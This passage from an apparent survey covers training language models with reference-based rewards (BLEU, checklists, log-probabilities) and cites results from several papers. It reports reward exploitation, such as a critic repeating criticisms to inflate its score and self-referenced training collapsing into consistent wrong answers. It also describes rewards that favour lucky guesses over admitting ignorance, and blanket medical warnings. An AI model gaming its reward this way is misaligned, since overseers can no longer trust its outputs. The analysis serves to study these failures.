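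In *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026), Xiao, Xu and Cao use a related reward that measures how probable the reference becomes once the model has given its own answer, so an answer that agrees with the reference in other words can get partial credit. *VR-CLI*, a method described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), applies the idea to fiction by rewarding a plan for the next chapter if it makes the real chapter easier to predict. A plan that fits the real chapter has at least followed the story, though other chapters could have been just as good.

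### Checklists written from a reference

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn each reference into a checklist of 7 to 20 items, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During GRPO, another model, GPT-4o mini, used the checklist to score the answers. In one version, it checked each item separately, and the score was the total weight of the items met divided by the total weight of all items. Essential items had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. On a checklist with one item of each of these three kinds, an answer that missed only the important item would score 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. In the version that worked best overall, GPT-4o mini read the whole checklist and gave a single mark from 1 to 10.

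They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a benchmark for which doctors wrote the scoring criteria.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge with the reference | 31.7% |
| Judge with a checklist written without the reference | 32.0% |
| Judge with a checklist written from the reference | 35.9% |
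| Judge with a human checklist | 34.8% |

Showing the judge the reference raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning the reference into a checklist added another 4.2. Checklists written by people worked about as well as those written by a model with access to the reference. In other experiments, a fixed list of general criteria did worse because it missed what each question required.

HealthBench scores answers by checklist, so it favours models trained on checklists. In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini was also the judge in both training and evaluation. Training on checklists also improved results on multiple-choice science questions, where a checklist can't directly influence the marking, though by less. Checklists are more likely to help in medicine than in opinion or fiction, because an expert's medical answer contains facts that any good answer needs. A checklist that includes a writer's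 inventions, such as the shopping complex's ice rink, would train the model to copy them.

### The reference model's habits and the loss of variety

The clearest new habit in *BLEUBERI* did not come from the references, although a model that trains on another model's answers could pick up its habits. After training on BLEU, Qwen2.5-3B began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", a word that fewer than 1% of the references contain. After training with the reward model, it began 70.6% of them with "Sure!" Chang and colleagues think that GRPO amplified a tendency from the model's earlier training. An extra word at the start barely lowers the BLEU score, so training on BLEU did little to suppress the habit.

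It is harder to rule out that the model copies the references' format. After BLEU training, 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers used headings, bold type or similar markup, compared with 48% after supervised fine-tuning on the same references. But the figure was 91% after training with the reward model, which does not use references. Training two copies of the model on the same prompts, with references that differ only in format, could separate copying from the model's own tendencies.

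Loss of variety is a more basic problem, because it can follow from the reward even if the references come from many different people. In the traffic example, the expected rewards for the three answers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so GRPO favours the commonest one, as minimum risk training does. If a penalty of strength *β* keeps the model near its starting point, the best it can do is to change the shares as follows:

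new share ∝ old share × e^(expected reward / *β*)

The symbol ∝ means the results are then scaled to add up to 100%. GRPO rescales rewards, which changes the effective strength of a given penalty but not which answer gains.

| Penalty | Too many cars | Accidents and roadworks | Braking | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.46 |
| *β* = 0.5 | 74.9% | 20.5% | 4.6% | 0.52 |
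| *β* = 0.1 | 97.5% | 2.4% | 0.1% | 0.59 |
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 |

A stronger penalty limits the loss of variety but doesn't remove it.

The average log-probability of the reference, unlike the average probability, is highest when the model's shares equal the human ones. If the model keeps the 60/30/10 split, its average log-probability is −0.90. If it moves to 90%, 8% and 2%, the average probability of the reference rises from 0.46 to 0.57, but the average log-probability falls to −1.21 because the rarer references have become so unlikely. Supervised fine-tuning maximises the same quantity, so its optimum is the same.

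The mathematics results fit this. When Llama always chose its most likely next token, training on probability and on log-probability gave nearly the same success rate, 44.2% and 43.3%. When it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the rates were 41.4% and 34.7%. The model trained on log-probability had evidently spread its probability over more alternatives, which is a disadvantage when only one answer is right but may be useful when many are good. A third approach, used in the DARL method, adds an explicit bonus for variety.

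*BLEUBERI* reports that training on BLEU did not harm creativity. On the creative tasks of one benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7 after training on BLEU and 67.2 after training on the reward model. But this benchmark judges only one answer to each prompt, so a model that writes the same good story for every user would do well on it. The repetition rates that several of these papers report have the same limitation, because they count repeated phrases within a single answer. Measuring the loss of variety would require collecting many answers to the same prompt before and after training and comparing how many different ideas they contain.

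### Longer and stronger optimisation

The BLEU runs were short, with one pass over at most 5,000 prompts, and exploits may appear only later in training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a model to criticise answers and rewards it for similarity to human criticisms. At first the reward was recall, the share of the human points that the model also made, and the model learned to make far too many criticisms. A measure that also included precision worked until late in training. Then the model began repeating the same criticisms, and the similarity reward rose while its verdicts on the answers got worse. The fix was to have the similarity scorer check for repetition first.

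BLEU's clipping blocks the simplest form of this exploit. Other exploits may remain, and a run of a few thousand prompts is too short to reveal them.

Checklists have weaknesses too. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B repeated more phrases in its stories after training with checklist rewards, and its repetition score rose from 11.51 to 13.58. The trained model also inserted stray symbols. In one story, a sentence about a reporter who "had covered small-town oddities for" continues with a string of underscores and signs. Either the checklist had no item about gibberish, or the judge overlooked it. The paper's own method, which compares stories in pairs and changes the criteria as training proceeds, lowered the repetition score to 7.52.

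Some methods train a model on references it produces itself. The model answers a question many times, and its most frequent answer becomes the reference. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that such training can improve a model at first and then collapse, as the model learns to give consistent answers whether or not they are correct. A reference from outside the model prevents this failure, though it may cover only some of the acceptable answers.

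Combining rewards made training more robust in translation, and it should help most when optimisation is strong. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives how training on an imperfect reward lowers the true reward, and why averaging several rewards reduces this drop. In *BLEUBERI*, adding the reward model to BLEU did not improve the results, but the run was so short that there may have been little reward exploitation to prevent.

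### Honesty and harmlessness

All these rewards measure how good an answer looks next to a reference. For honesty this is not enough, because whether a statement is honest depends on what the speaker knows, and a reference records only what its writer knew. Consider what happens when the writer and the model know different things:

| | Reference gives the answer | Reference says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
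| Model knows the answer | rewards telling the truth | rewards pretending not to know |
| Model doesn't know | rewards a lucky guess | rewards honesty |

The model that learned to output "I don't know" from Reddit answers is an example of the problem in the top right cell. The problem in the bottom left cell is probably more common, since most references give an answer. If a model lacks the answer and generates three guesses and one "I don't know", a guess that happens to match the reference gets the highest reward. The "I don't know" gets about as little as the wrong guesses, or less if the wrong guesses share more words with the reference.

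Developers can reduce this mismatch by testing what the model knows and writing the reference to match, though they would have to repeat the test as training changes the model. Log-probability rewards help in a more limited way. They heavily penalize a model for assigning very low probability to the right answer, so it learns not to be "*confidently* wrong", as Kwiatkowski and colleagues put it. But the penalty applies to the model's internal probabilities, and users see only the text it writes.

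Training for harmlessness is difficult because the same words can be right for one request and wrong for another. Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether they can also take ibuprofen, and the reference is "No, because ibuprofen with warfarin can cause bleeding". The crude word count gives 0.88 to "No, because ibuprofen with alcohol can cause bleeding", which gets the reason wrong, and 0 to "Avoid it, since your blood thinner makes haemorrhage likelier", which is correct. A metric that compares meaning might fix this, but even a perfect one would give full marks to a model that has learned to answer every question about medicines with a warning, as long as the warning fits this case.

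Training on reference answers can teach a model when a warning is needed only if the training set also contains similar requests with different right answers, such as the same question from someone who takes no other medicine. A model that always warns will then lose points on the requests that need no warning. A checklist can also include the reason for the warning as a separate, heavily weighted item. But a judge that reads the answer can check only whether the model gave the reason, not whether the reason led to the answer. A better test is to change the relevant fact in the request and see whether the advice changes.

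The published results include little evidence on harmlessness. *BLEUBERI* trained and tested its models on general requests, and its agreement study left out prompts that any of the reference models had refused to answer. This removed only a few prompts, but they were the ones where harmlessness was most likely to matter. The BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B used typical refusal phrases in 2.3% of its answers, compared with 4.3% for the version trained with a reward model. These rates don't show which model behaved better, because we don't know which of the requests deserved a refusal.
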